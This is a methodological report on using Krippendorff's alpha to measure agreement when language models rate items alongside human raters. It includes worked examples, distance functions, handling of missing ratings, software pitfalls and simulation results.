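# Language models as extra raters beside humans: Krippendorff's alpha, missing ratings, and what a change in agreement means

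## What agreement statistics measure and why a model joins the panel

Researchers who turn texts, images or other material into data often have several people label the same material, then use an agreement statistic to measure how closely the labels match. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when all the labels match and 0 when they match no better than random labelling would. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly added labels from a large language model and recalculated alpha with those labels included.

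Suppose three people sort news articles into "report" and "opinion". A model sorts the same articles, the researcher adds its labels as a fourth column, and alpha falls. Alpha may have fallen because the model is bad at the task, because it uses a different but defensible boundary between the two categories, or because it labelled difficult articles that the people skipped.

*PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written peer reviews, reports how alpha changes when a model's ratings are added to those of human reviewers. The items are papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and the labels are the reviewers' overall ratings. For 2021, the human reviewers had an alpha of 0.367. Adding DeepSeek's ratings lowered it to 0.122, while adding GPT-5's ratings instead raised it to 0.390. *PRAIB* interprets a fall as a sign that the model diverges from the human consensus, which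 is a natural interpretation, but alpha can also fall for other reasons.

In this report, an item is one thing that raters label, such as an article or a paper. A rater is a person or model that assigns labels, and a panel is all the raters whose labels go into one agreement figure. The codebook is the written instructions and category definitions that the raters follow. Human-only alpha measures agreement among the people alone, and mixed-panel alpha measures agreement among the people and one or more models together.

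### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence about reliability, which is whether other raters using the same codebook would give the same labels. Whether the labels are right is a separate question, called validity. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set conditions for inferring reliability from agreement. The raters must work independently and from common instructions, the items should be a random sample of the material being studied, and the raters should be ordinary enough that a researcher could find more like them. When those conditions hold, a high alpha suggests that another panel would have produced much the same data.

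Agreement among raters does not show that the data are correct. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare raters to witnesses of an event, who can agree on something false because they share a prejudice. A codebook can even increase agreement while making the measurement less valid. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give the example of a rule that counts occurrences of a keyword. Anyone can replicate the count, but it may be a poor measure of the concept the researcher had in mind.

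Researchers usually treat reliability as at least necessary for validity, because if raters contradict one another, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, reject the underlying assumption that every text has exactly one correct classification. Two careful readers may classify an ambiguous text differently without either making a mistake. This is a good objection, but it is of limited help in interpreting a low alpha. Careless reading and real ambiguity can produce the same figure, and a researcher can tell them apart only by examining the disputed items.

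### Correcting for chance

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that some matches would occur even if neither rater read the items, and their number depends on how common each label is.

Take two raters who label 100 texts as positive or negative and differ on 6 of them. Raw agreement is 94%. Alpha sets the observed disagreement, D_o, against the expected disagreement, D_e, which is how often two labels would differ if one drew them at random from all 200:

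alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

If half of the 200 labels are positive, a random pair of labels differs about half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50), and alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.50 = 0.88. If only 10% are positive, a random pair differs about 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18), and alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.18, or about 0.67. Adjusting for sample size changes only the third decimal place of alpha.

The counts help explain the difference between the two figures. In the balanced set, the raters agree on 47 positives and 47 negatives and disagree on 6 texts. In the lopsided set, they agree on 7 positives and 87 negatives and again disagree on 6. They therefore agree on only 7 of the 13 texts that at least one of them called positive. If the purpose of the study is to find the positive texts, the resulting list is unreliable despite the 94% overall agreement.

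Differences this large occur in practice. Nakamura and colleagues, all doctoral students in political science, each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Their mean raw agreement on whether a text concerned fiscal policy was 88.0%, and alpha was 0.734. Their raw agreement on whether a text portrayed "Western dysfunction" was slightly higher, at 88.7%, but alpha was 0.392. A coefficient can also be negative. Artstein and Poesio describe a dialogue task in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

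### The dispute over rare categories

Many statisticians regard this behaviour as a defect. The complaint goes back at least to two 1990 papers by Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, who called it a paradox that high agreement can produce a low coefficient. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* later discussed 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities" across agreement indices. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) argues that the fault lies in the chance term, because the formula for expected agreement treats all the ratings as if they were made at random, when at most a small portion can have been.

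In Gwet's alternative, AC1, the agreement expected by chance shrinks as one category comes to dominate. With two categories and a share p of positive labels, this expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. For the balanced set above, AC1 is 0.88, the same as alpha. For the lopsided set, the expected agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.93, compared with 0.67 for alpha.

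The critics are also right that alpha can be unstable when one label is rare. If one label changes so that the two raters differ on a seventh text, alpha falls from 0.88 to 0.86 in the balanced set. In the lopsided set it falls from 0.67 to 0.63 if the text was one of the shared negatives, and to about 0.60 if it was one of the shared positives. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, an older coefficient that is also sensitive to rare labels.

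Defenders of the older coefficients answer that a low value here is correct. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues as saying that high reliability is hard to reach, by any measure, when the subjects are nearly all alike. Eighty-seven easy negatives give little evidence that the raters can recognise a positive. Menzner and Leidner point out a problem with AC1, which can be well above zero even when the raters' labels have nothing to do with the items. If two raters each mark a random tenth of the texts positive without reading them, they will agree on about 82% of the texts. Alpha will be close to 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be about 0.78.

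If the coefficient is meant to measure reliability, that example is a strong argument for alpha in any study that looks for a rare label. In some tasks, though, agreement on absence matters a great deal. Menzner and Leidner mention aircraft engineers who work through a list of possible defects, where nearly every box should stay empty. They advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it. With those figures, a reader can see how much of a low alpha comes from rarity.

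### The family of coefficients

Alpha belongs to a group of coefficients that mostly share the form (A_o − A_e)/(1 − A_e), where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha expresses the same idea in terms of disagreement. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define A_e. The table gives their original forms, but statisticians have since extended several of them.

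| Coefficient | Raters | What "chance" means | Accepts gaps? | Accepts ordered scales? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each rater labels at random, in that rater's own proportions | No | Only in a weighted version |
| Scott's pi | Two | Both raters label at random, in the proportions of their pooled labels | No | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | As for Scott's pi, with the labels of all raters pooled | No; every item needs the same number of ratings | Only in later weighted versions |
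| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Random pairs from the pooled labels, leaving out items with a single rating | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | A term based on pooled proportions that shrinks as one category dominates | Yes | Through its weighted version, AC2 |

Fleiss's kappa has a misleading name because, as Artstein and Poesio explain, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. The distinction matters because Cohen's kappa treats differences in how often the raters use each label as part of chance. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two raters agree on 70 of 100 utterances, but one labels 40 utterances as statements and the other labels 30. Pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348. The gap is tiny here but grows as the raters' label frequencies diverge. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa therefore gives higher scores for systematic disagreement. The objection has some force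 when one rater is a model that applies a label far more often than people do.

When no category dominates, the choice of coefficient often matters little. Gwet applied several coefficients to a small dataset of Krippendorff's, with four raters, twelve items, five categories and some missing ratings. Alpha was 0.743, Fleiss' kappa was 0.761 and AC1 was 0.775. Alpha is popular in studies with models more for its convenience than for the values it gives, since it takes any number of raters, allows missing ratings and works on several kinds of scale.

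### Conventional cut-offs

Researchers conventionally rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. This convention comes from Krippendorff's work on content analysis. Computational linguists adopted it after Carletta recommended kappa to them in 1996, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. That article also included Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the labels will be used, but researchers repeated the caveat less often than the thresholds. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) later re-examined the 0.8 cut-off, noting that content analysts in the 1970s wanted to correlate two variables, while computational linguists use their data differently.

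Hayes and Krippendorff say the minimum acceptable alpha depends on the research problem. In one of their examples, five raters judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles, with many ratings missing, and reached an alpha of 0.76. By resampling the data, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The labels are therefore very likely reliable enough for a study that needs an alpha of at least 0.70, but very likely not for one that needs at least 0.80.

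Landis and Koch proposed another set of labels, calling kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and so on. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands to be arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that they do not carry over to AC1. Authors still mix up the two schemes. *PRAIB* describes its human-only values, which run from 0.176 to 0.367, as "slight to fair" by Krippendorff's standards, but those labels are Landis and Koch's, and all of the values are too low to be acceptable under Krippendorff's convention.

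The convention, applied strictly, would also reject much human labelling. Only 3 of the 14 tasks in Nakamura and colleagues' study reached 0.667, although the raters had no training or practice round and would probably have done better with preparation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers report their human raters, reports an average alpha of 0.585 for people, which it describes as decent, and 0.606 for the best model. The human-only alpha on the same items is a more informative benchmark for judging a model than 0.80.

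### Three uses of a model

Much of the interest in using models as raters comes from their lower cost. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, mention an earlier study that paid professional programmers $60 an hour to judge 420 summaries of computer code, with three ratings for each. A model could answer hundreds of these queries for the price of one person's hour. But a researcher first wants evidence that the model labels as people do, and can include the model in the agreement calculation in three ways.

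A researcher can add the model as an extra rater while keeping all the human raters, then compare the mixed panel's alpha with the human-only alpha, as *PRAIB* does.

In substitution, the model takes one person's place. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, remove each person in turn, put the model's labels in the same cells, and recalculate alpha. Panel size and the pattern of gaps stay fixed, so the comparison is cleaner than with addition. They then test statistically whether the change is small enough to ignore. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on the automatic scoring of students' answers, replaces each human rater in this way and then two at once, with at least one person left as a check.

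The model can also be a system under test, with the human labels as the standard. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares a model's scores for ten conversations with those of experts and obtains an alpha of 0.222. The guide takes this as a sign of a poor prompt or poor expert labels. The result hardly supports a more definite conclusion, because ten conversations are very few and alpha is symmetric. Swapping the experts' scores with the model's would leave alpha unchanged, so it can't show which set is at fault. A researcher who trusts the human labels learns more from the model's accuracy and a count of each kind of error.

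### How the practice arose

The early work dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models that have since been overtaken. In 2023 Gilardi and colleagues compared a model's labels with reference labels made by people, and found that the model matched them more often than paid crowd workers did. Ahmed and colleagues measured agreement between individual raters, running six models on ten software-engineering tasks and calculating alpha for every pair of raters, human or model. When the task was to judge whether a variable's name suited its value, pairs of people had a mean alpha of 0.52, and pairs of one person and one model had a mean of 0.49, averaged over the three strongest models. When the task was to decide whether a change to a program had dealt with an automatic warning about its code, the two human raters reached 0.80, and the mean for pairs of one person and one model was 0.15. Ahmed and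 colleagues also warned against replacing more than one person per item with models, because models tend to agree with one another and can inflate the result.

Agreement still depends on the task with newer models. Nakamura and colleagues compared their own labels with those of 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. On the seven tasks where the three people agreed most, human-only alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, human-only alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44.

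## Computing Krippendorff's alpha when ratings are missing

Researchers rarely get a complete table of ratings. People run out of time or skip the hardest texts, and a model sometimes returns an answer that matches no category in the codebook. In *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) shows how to calculate alpha from an incomplete table. In his example, four raters sort 12 items into categories numbered 1 to 5, and a dot marks a missing rating.

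| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | . | . | . |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | . | 3 |
| Rater C | . | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | . |
| Rater D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | . |
| Ratings on the item (m) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

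Seven of the 48 cells are empty, which leaves 41 ratings. The raters agree completely on eight of the items that have at least two ratings. They split three to one on items 2 and 8, and each chose a different category on item 6.

### From ratings to a coincidence matrix

The calculation compares pairs of ratings within each item. Item 2 has the ratings 2, 2, 3 and 2. Each of the four ratings pairs with the other three, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs when each pair is counted in both directions. Six of these are a 2 with another 2, three are a 2 with the 3, and three are the 3 with a 2. Counting both directions means that it doesn't matter which rater gave which rating.

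An item with m ratings has m(m − 1) pairs, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1). For item 2 the weight is 1/3, so its 12 pairs add up to 4, the number of ratings on the item. The weighted pairs go into a coincidence matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each category. Here is what five of the items put into it:

| Item | Ratings | Pairs | Weight | Added to the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
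| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1/2 | 3 in cell 1–1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 12 | 1/3 | 2 in cell 2–2, 1 in cell 2–3, 1 in cell 3–2 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 1/3 | 1/3 in each of 12 cells off the diagonal |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 in cell 1–1 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | none | nothing |

Item 12 drops out because only rater B rated it. A single rating makes 1 × 0 = 0 pairs, so it is evidence neither of agreement nor of disagreement. The other 40 ratings are pairable, meaning that at least one other rater rated the same item. (One sentence in Krippendorff's text has the lone rating "does contribute" to agreement or disagreement. This is a slip, since the same sentence ends with an instruction to ignore it.)

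Adding up all the items gives the full matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| **2** | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| **4** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

The diagonal holds the matches and the other cells hold the mismatches. Each row total is the number of pairable ratings in that category. Category 3 has a total of 10, although the raters used it 11 times, because the 3 on item 12 has no other rating to pair with.

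The mismatches add up to 8, so the observed disagreement is

D_o = 8/40 = 0.200

For the expected disagreement, imagine writing the 40 pairable ratings on slips of paper, mixing them in a bag and drawing two. There are 40 × 39 = 1560 ways to draw a first and a second slip. In 9×8 + 13×12 + 10×9 + 5×4 + 3×2 = 344 of them the two slips carry the same category, so

D_e = 1 − 344/1560 = 0.779

alpha = 1 − 0.200/0.779 = 0.743

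The factors of 39, 8, 12 and so on come from drawing the second slip without returning the first to the bag. Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa calculate chance agreement as if the first slip were returned, which would lower D_e to 0.760 and the coefficient to 0.737. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

With so few items, a single item can strongly affect alpha. Item 6 accounts for half of the observed disagreement. Hughes's (2021) article on the software package *krippendorffsalpha* reports that alpha rises to 0.857 when that item is removed.

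### Why each pair has the weight 1/(m − 1)

On an item with m ratings, each rating forms a pair with each of the m − 1 others. Each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1), so the weights of a rating's pairs always add up to 1. Without the weight, an item with four ratings would add 12 pairs to the matrix and an item with two ratings would add 2, giving the first item six times the influence for twice as many ratings.

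The same weight leads to a second way of writing D_o, which is easier to interpret. For each item u, let d_u be the share of its pairs that disagree:

d_u = (disagreeing pairs on item u) / (m_u(m_u − 1))

The item's contribution to the mismatches in the matrix is its number of disagreeing pairs divided by m_u − 1, which equals m_u × d_u. Adding these contributions over all items with at least two ratings, and dividing by the number of pairable ratings n, gives

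D_o = (1/n) × Σ m_u d_u

So D_o is the average of the items' disagreements, weighted by each item's number of ratings. In the example, d_u is 0.5 for items 2 and 8, 1 for item 6, and 0 for the rest, so D_o is again (4×0.5 + 4×1 + 4×0.5)/40 = 0.200.

An item with more ratings therefore has more weight. The four raters of item 6 all disagree with one another, which adds 4/40 = 0.10 to D_o. If the two raters of item 11 had disagreed, they would have added only 2/40 = 0.05.

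This weighting is a choice, and other choices are possible. Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022), in *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, write alpha's observed disagreement in the same form and compare several ways of weighting items when they estimate raw agreement from incomplete tables. Applying three of their weightings to the 4-by-12 table, with D_e unchanged, gives these results:

| Weight of each item | D_o | Resulting coefficient |
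|---|---|---|
| The same for every item | 2/11 = 0.182 | 0.767 |
| Its number of ratings, as in alpha | 8/40 = 0.200 | 0.743 |
| Its number of pairs | 12/55 = 0.218 | 0.720 |

The coefficient is highest with equal weights because the raters happen to agree on all the items with fewer than four ratings. If every item had the same number of ratings, the three rows would be identical.

Nørregaard and Derczynski show that when the gaps are unrelated to how much raters agree on an item, all these weightings estimate the same quantity and differ only in how much the estimate varies by chance. In tests, weighting by the number of ratings gave a steadier estimate than equal weights on seven of eight sets of labels from four public datasets. This modestly favours alpha's weighting, but only if the gaps are unrelated to agreement. A project that sends disputed items to extra raters breaks this condition,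 and the disputed items then carry the most weight.

Some published formulas omit the weight 1/(m − 1). *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research Through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) explains how to calculate alpha for studies that use ATLAS.ti, but its general formula counts every pair in full. For two raters the weight is 1, so the formula gives the usual result, but for the 4-by-12 table it gives 0.710 instead of 0.743. Anyone checking a hand calculation against that guide needs to restore the weight first.

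### Distance functions

So far every mismatch has counted the same. That suits categories without an order, such as topics, but if the numbers 1 to 5 are grades of quality, confusing a 1 with a 2 is a smaller disagreement than confusing a 1 with a 4. A distance function states how much each mismatch counts. Write o_ck for the entry of the coincidence matrix in row c and column k, n_c and n_k for the totals of those categories, and δ_ck for the distance between them. Then

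alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ o_ck δ_ck / Σ n_c n_k δ_ck

where both sums run over every pair of different categories once. Krippendorff gives distance functions for four common kinds of scale, and the choice makes a considerable difference to the example:

| Scale | Distance between c and k | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (names only) | 1 for any mismatch | 1 | 1 | 0.743 |
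| Ordinal (ranks) | The square of the number of ratings from c to k, counting half of those at c and half of those at k | 11² = 121 | 30² = 900 | 0.815 |
| Interval (equal steps) | (c − k)² | 1 | 9 | 0.849 |
| Ratio (equal steps from a true zero) | ((c − k)/(c + k))² | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.797 |

Grades have an order but no fixed spacing, so Krippendorff's ordinal distance between two grades counts the ratings that lie between them, plus half the ratings at each end. The distance from 1 to 2 is half of the nine 1s plus half of the thirteen 2s, or 4.5 + 6.5 = 11. The distance from 1 to 4 is 4.5 + 13 + 10 + 2.5 = 30. A step between two common grades is therefore larger than a step between two rare ones.

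On a ratio scale, a difference is measured relative to the size of the numbers, so the distance between 1 and 2 is 0.11 but the distance between 4 and 5 is 0.012. The ratio result is below the interval result because most of the disagreement in the example is among the lower numbers.

Only the proportions among the distances in each row of the table matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number multiplies both sums by that number and leaves alpha unchanged. The sizes of the distances therefore can't be compared between rows. With just two categories there is only one distance, which cancels out, so a study with yes-or-no labels coded as, say, 1 and 2 gets the same alpha from all four functions.

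Interval alpha is higher than nominal alpha here because the raters mostly confused neighbouring categories. Three-quarters of the weighted mismatches are between neighbours such as 1 and 2, compared with about half of the mismatches expected by chance. A single different rating could reverse this order. If rater C had given item 8 a 5 instead of a 2, nominal alpha would rise only from 0.743 to 0.747, but interval alpha would drop from 0.849 to 0.626. Interval alpha squares the difference between ratings, so a mismatch between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

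Squaring the differences makes the result sensitive to a few extreme ratings. Hughes warns that using plain differences instead "proves disastrous", because the coefficient is then substantially too low on average and tends to lead to wrong conclusions about agreement.

### Choosing a distance

The choice should depend on what the labels mean. Party names and topics are nominal, and grades from "poor" to "excellent" are ordinal. Calendar years are interval data because the gap from 1990 to 2000 equals the gap from 2000 to 2010, but year zero is arbitrary. Counts, prices and durations are ratio data because they also have a true zero. Krippendorff also gives functions for circular scales, such as the hours on a clock, and for scales that run between two opposite poles. González-Prieto and colleagues treat the distance as part of the data because it expresses what the categories mean in the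 problem under study.

Choosing a distance is hardest for scores from 1 to 5. An interval distance assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which few codebooks justify. The ordinal distance avoids this assumption but depends on how often the panel uses each score, so a new rater who gives many 3s changes the distances as well as the ratings. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it and uses the same one for all the panels being compared.

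The researcher should choose the distance before seeing the ratings. The four values for the example run from 0.743 to 0.849, so the same table falls below the conventional 0.80 with a nominal or ratio distance and passes with an ordinal or interval one. A researcher who calculates all four and reports the highest is choosing the distance by its result. The researcher can still calculate the others afterwards as a description, provided the main coefficient stays fixed. A large gap between the nominal and interval values is a clue to whether raters disagree between nearby ratings or between opposite ends of the scale.

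### What alpha does about gaps

Alpha is calculated from the pairs of ratings that exist. It does not estimate the missing ratings or correct for the reasons they are missing. Textbooks and papers commonly credit alpha with dealing with missing ratings, but this is true only in the sense that the formula still produces a number. For example, *Inter-Annotator Agreement III* (Zhao, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, lists skipped items among the problems that alpha "handles", and *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) describes alpha's capacity "to manage missing data".

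Martín-Morató and Mesaros (2021), in *What is the ground truth?*, had 133 students mark which of ten sounds, such as footsteps or a siren, they heard in 3,930 short recordings. Five students heard each recording, so in a table with a column for every student, about 96% of the cells are empty. Alpha for the whole table was 0.696. That figure comes from comparing the five students who heard each recording, and the other 128 have no effect on that recording's observed disagreement. It can still be a fair estimate for the whole group because the researchers assigned recordings to students at random.

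Deleting ratings at random leaves an item's d_u unchanged on average. Nørregaard and Derczynski prove this for any item that keeps at least two ratings. Item 2, for example, has ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 2, so half of its pairs disagree and d_u is 0.5. Deleting the 3 leaves three identical ratings and a d_u of 0. Deleting any one of the 2s leaves 2, 2 and 3, and a d_u of 2/3. The four deletions are equally likely, so the average is (0 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3)/4 = 0.5, the original value. The result does not hold when ratings are missing selectively, for instance because people skipped the texts they found confusing.

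Using the available pairs is still better than the common alternative of deleting every item with a missing rating. CRAN's *Package {irr}*, the manual for a set of agreement functions in the statistical language R, describes one test, Bhapkar's, that omits incomplete items. In the 4-by-12 example, this would remove items 1, 10, 11 and 12, and alpha on the remaining eight would be 0.653. Three of the deleted items had at least two ratings in perfect agreement, so deleting them discards evidence of agreement and makes the panel look less reliable than it was.

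### Missing codes and lone ratings in software

Most errors with missing ratings happen before the calculation starts. Spreadsheets and survey programs often record a gap as 0, 9 or 99, and software that doesn't recognise the code will count it as a sixth category. If every gap in the example becomes 99, nominal alpha falls from 0.743 to 0.577. Interval alpha falls from 0.849 to 0.289, because some raters now appear to differ by more than 90 points. Software can't determine from the number alone whether 99 marks a gap, because 99 is also a valid label for nominal data. *test icr kripp alpha*, a test file for the R package tidycomm, deliberately uses it as an ordinary label.

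The common tools also differ in the layout they expect and in what they do with an item that has only one rating.

| Software | Layout | How to enter a gap | Lone ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| irr, function kripp.alpha (R) | One row per rater | NA | Left out |
| krippendorffsalpha (R) | One row per item | NA | Left out of D_o, but apparently counted in D_e |
| K-Alpha Calculator (website) | One row per item | NA, never a blank | Left out |
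| NLTK (Python) | A list of records, each with a rater, an item and a label | Omit the record | Left out |

The entry for krippendorffsalpha is based on the package's printed output. Hughes writes that the package ignores any item with fewer than two ratings, and gives 0.7429 as the nominal result for the example, but the exact value is 0.7434. Leaving the lone 3 out of D_o while including it in D_e gives 0.7429. The same procedure also matches, to seven decimal places, the figure the package prints after removing item 6. The difference is trivial here, but in a study where most items have only one rating, D_e would mainly reflect items that can't show disagreement, and alpha could be much too high or too low.

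Marzi and colleagues' website is the clearest of the four on this point. For the same example, it reports 11 valid items and 40 pairable ratings next to alpha. The output in *kripp.alpha*, Lemon's help page for the irr function, gives four correct results but lists 12 subjects, although only 11 enter the calculation.

NLTK, a Python library for language processing, reserves no value for missing ratings, so a researcher who records one as "NA" adds a category. Lippincott's alpha function, in *Source code for nltk.metrics.agreement*, skips items with fewer than two labels and multiplies each remaining item's disagreement by its number of labels, as derived above. It also returns 1 when every label in the data is the same, although D_o and D_e are then both zero and the formula gives 0/0. A panel that answered "no" to everything therefore gets a perfect score.

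Old versions can be wrong in other ways. Debian's *agreement.py*, an earlier version of the NLTK file, divides the disagreement by the number of pairs there would be if every rater had rated every item, which makes D_o 0.167 instead of 0.200 in the example. Reports should therefore give the software's version as well as its name.

Accepting a function's default distance can also give the wrong alpha. *Simpledorff*, LightTag's description of a Python tool, quotes an older Python function that uses the interval distance unless the user specifies another. Someone who numbers five unordered topics from 1 to 5 and accepts the default would get 0.849 for the example instead of 0.743. Hughes lists (x − y)², which puts neighbouring ranks equally far apart, as the ordinal distance. This is Krippendorff's interval distance, and it gives 0.849 instead of 0.815.

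R's icr package can mishandle ratings stored as text. According to Staudt, L'Ecuyer and Chan, in *Package 'icr'*, its function converts text to numbers with as.factor, which normally sorts the words alphabetically. "Low", "medium" and "high" would then become 2, 3 and 1, and an ordinal or interval alpha would place "high" next to "low". A text code such as "missing" would become a category with its own number. Converting labels to numbers by hand, and missing ratings to NA, avoids both problems.

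A blank cell can mean that the rater chose no label or that the rater never rated the item. Martín-Morató and Mesaros recorded a 0 when a student left "siren" unmarked, since this reported that there was no siren, and a dash when the student never received the recording. CRAN's *Package {mvalpha}*, which covers tasks where a rater may choose several labels or none, uses NULL for an empty set of labels and NA for a missing rating. Studies with models need a similar rule. If the codebook offers "cannot tell" as a category, a model that chooses it has given a rating, but an answer that was cut off or matched no category counts as missing.

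The simplest safeguard is to run the 4-by-12 table through the software before using it on new data. This is especially worthwhile with tools that take the whole table of ratings as input, such as the Python package *Fast Krippendorff* (Castro, 2017), because a table with its rows and columns exchanged will usually run without an error. In the example, that mistake treats the 12 items as raters and gives a nominal alpha of −0.055. The interval alpha is the best check on whether the software leaves out lone ratings, because it is 0.849 if they are left out and 0.846 if they are counted in D_e. The nominal alpha rounds to 0.743 in both cases.

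## When missing ratings distort alpha

How to interpret alpha for an incomplete table depends on why ratings are missing. If a rater ran out of time halfway through a shuffled list, the completed ratings are a fair sample of the full table, but if the rater skipped every text that was hard to classify, the remaining ratings make the task look easier than it is.

Here, ratings are missing at random when the gaps have nothing to do with the item or its label, and missing selectively when the gaps are more common for some kinds of item. Statisticians use similar terms differently, as Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data*. Statisticians call ratings "missing completely at random" when every rating has the same chance of being absent, and "missing at random" when that chance depends on something else in the data, such as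 the length of the text. Ratings are "missing not at random" when the chance depends on the absent rating itself, for example because a rater leaves a blank instead of giving the lowest grade. The last two are both selective, but the difference matters because a researcher can adjust for a recorded text length and not for a label that nobody wrote down.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* distinguishes ratings lost by accident from ratings missing by design, where each rater was meant to see only part of the material. Planned gaps are random if the researcher assigned the items by lot.

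### Gaps that fall at random

The best evidence on randomly missing ratings comes from *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016), which used simulated ratings with a known level of agreement. Its 81 settings covered every combination of 50, 100 or 200 items; 3, 5 or 10 raters; 2, 3 or 5 categories; and low, moderate or high agreement. Each setting had 1,000 datasets, and true alpha ranged from 0.40 to 0.93 across settings.

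In three of the settings, all with 100 items, they then deleted 10%, 25% or 50% of the ratings at random. They calculated alpha from the remaining pairs and Fleiss' kappa from the items that still had every rating. For each coefficient they also calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of datasets. The interval's coverage is the share of datasets in which it actually contains the true value.

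| Setting | Ratings deleted | Alpha: bias | Alpha: coverage | Fleiss' kappa: bias | Fleiss' kappa: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 2 categories, low agreement | 25% | −0.5% | 94.3% | −1.4% | 94.3% |
| | 50% | −0.7% | 93.9% | −25.9% | 40.8% |
| 5 raters, 5 categories, high agreement | 25% | 0.0% | 94.7% | +8.3% | 67.7% |
| | 50% | 0.0% | 93.6% | −25.7% | 13.3% |
| 10 raters, 3 categories, medium agreement | 25% | 0.0% | 95.2% | −7.8% | 65.5% |
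| | 50% | −0.1% | 94.8% | −23.7% | 33.3% |

When 10% of the ratings were missing, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa both had a bias below 1% and confidence interval coverage of at least 92.9%. When half were missing, alpha was still accurate, but Fleiss' kappa was about a quarter too low.

Kappa did badly because so few items kept all their ratings. If each rating has a 50% chance of being deleted, an item with five raters keeps all five with a probability of 1/32, so about 3 items in 100 stay complete. About 81 keep at least two ratings, and alpha uses all of those items. *Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025) uses a version of Fleiss' kappa that avoids this weakness by averaging the agreement on every item with at least two ratings.

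Deleting incomplete items does much less harm with two raters. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) simulated pairs of raters labelling 100 items and removed up to 30% of each rater's labels at random. Cohen's kappa on the remaining complete items was within 0.003 of its original value on average, and they recommend this method for its simplicity. Their advice is compatible with the warning from Zapf and colleagues, because about half the items stay complete in their simulation, while almost none do in the case Zapf and colleagues describe. With two raters, alpha is also calculated from only the complete items.

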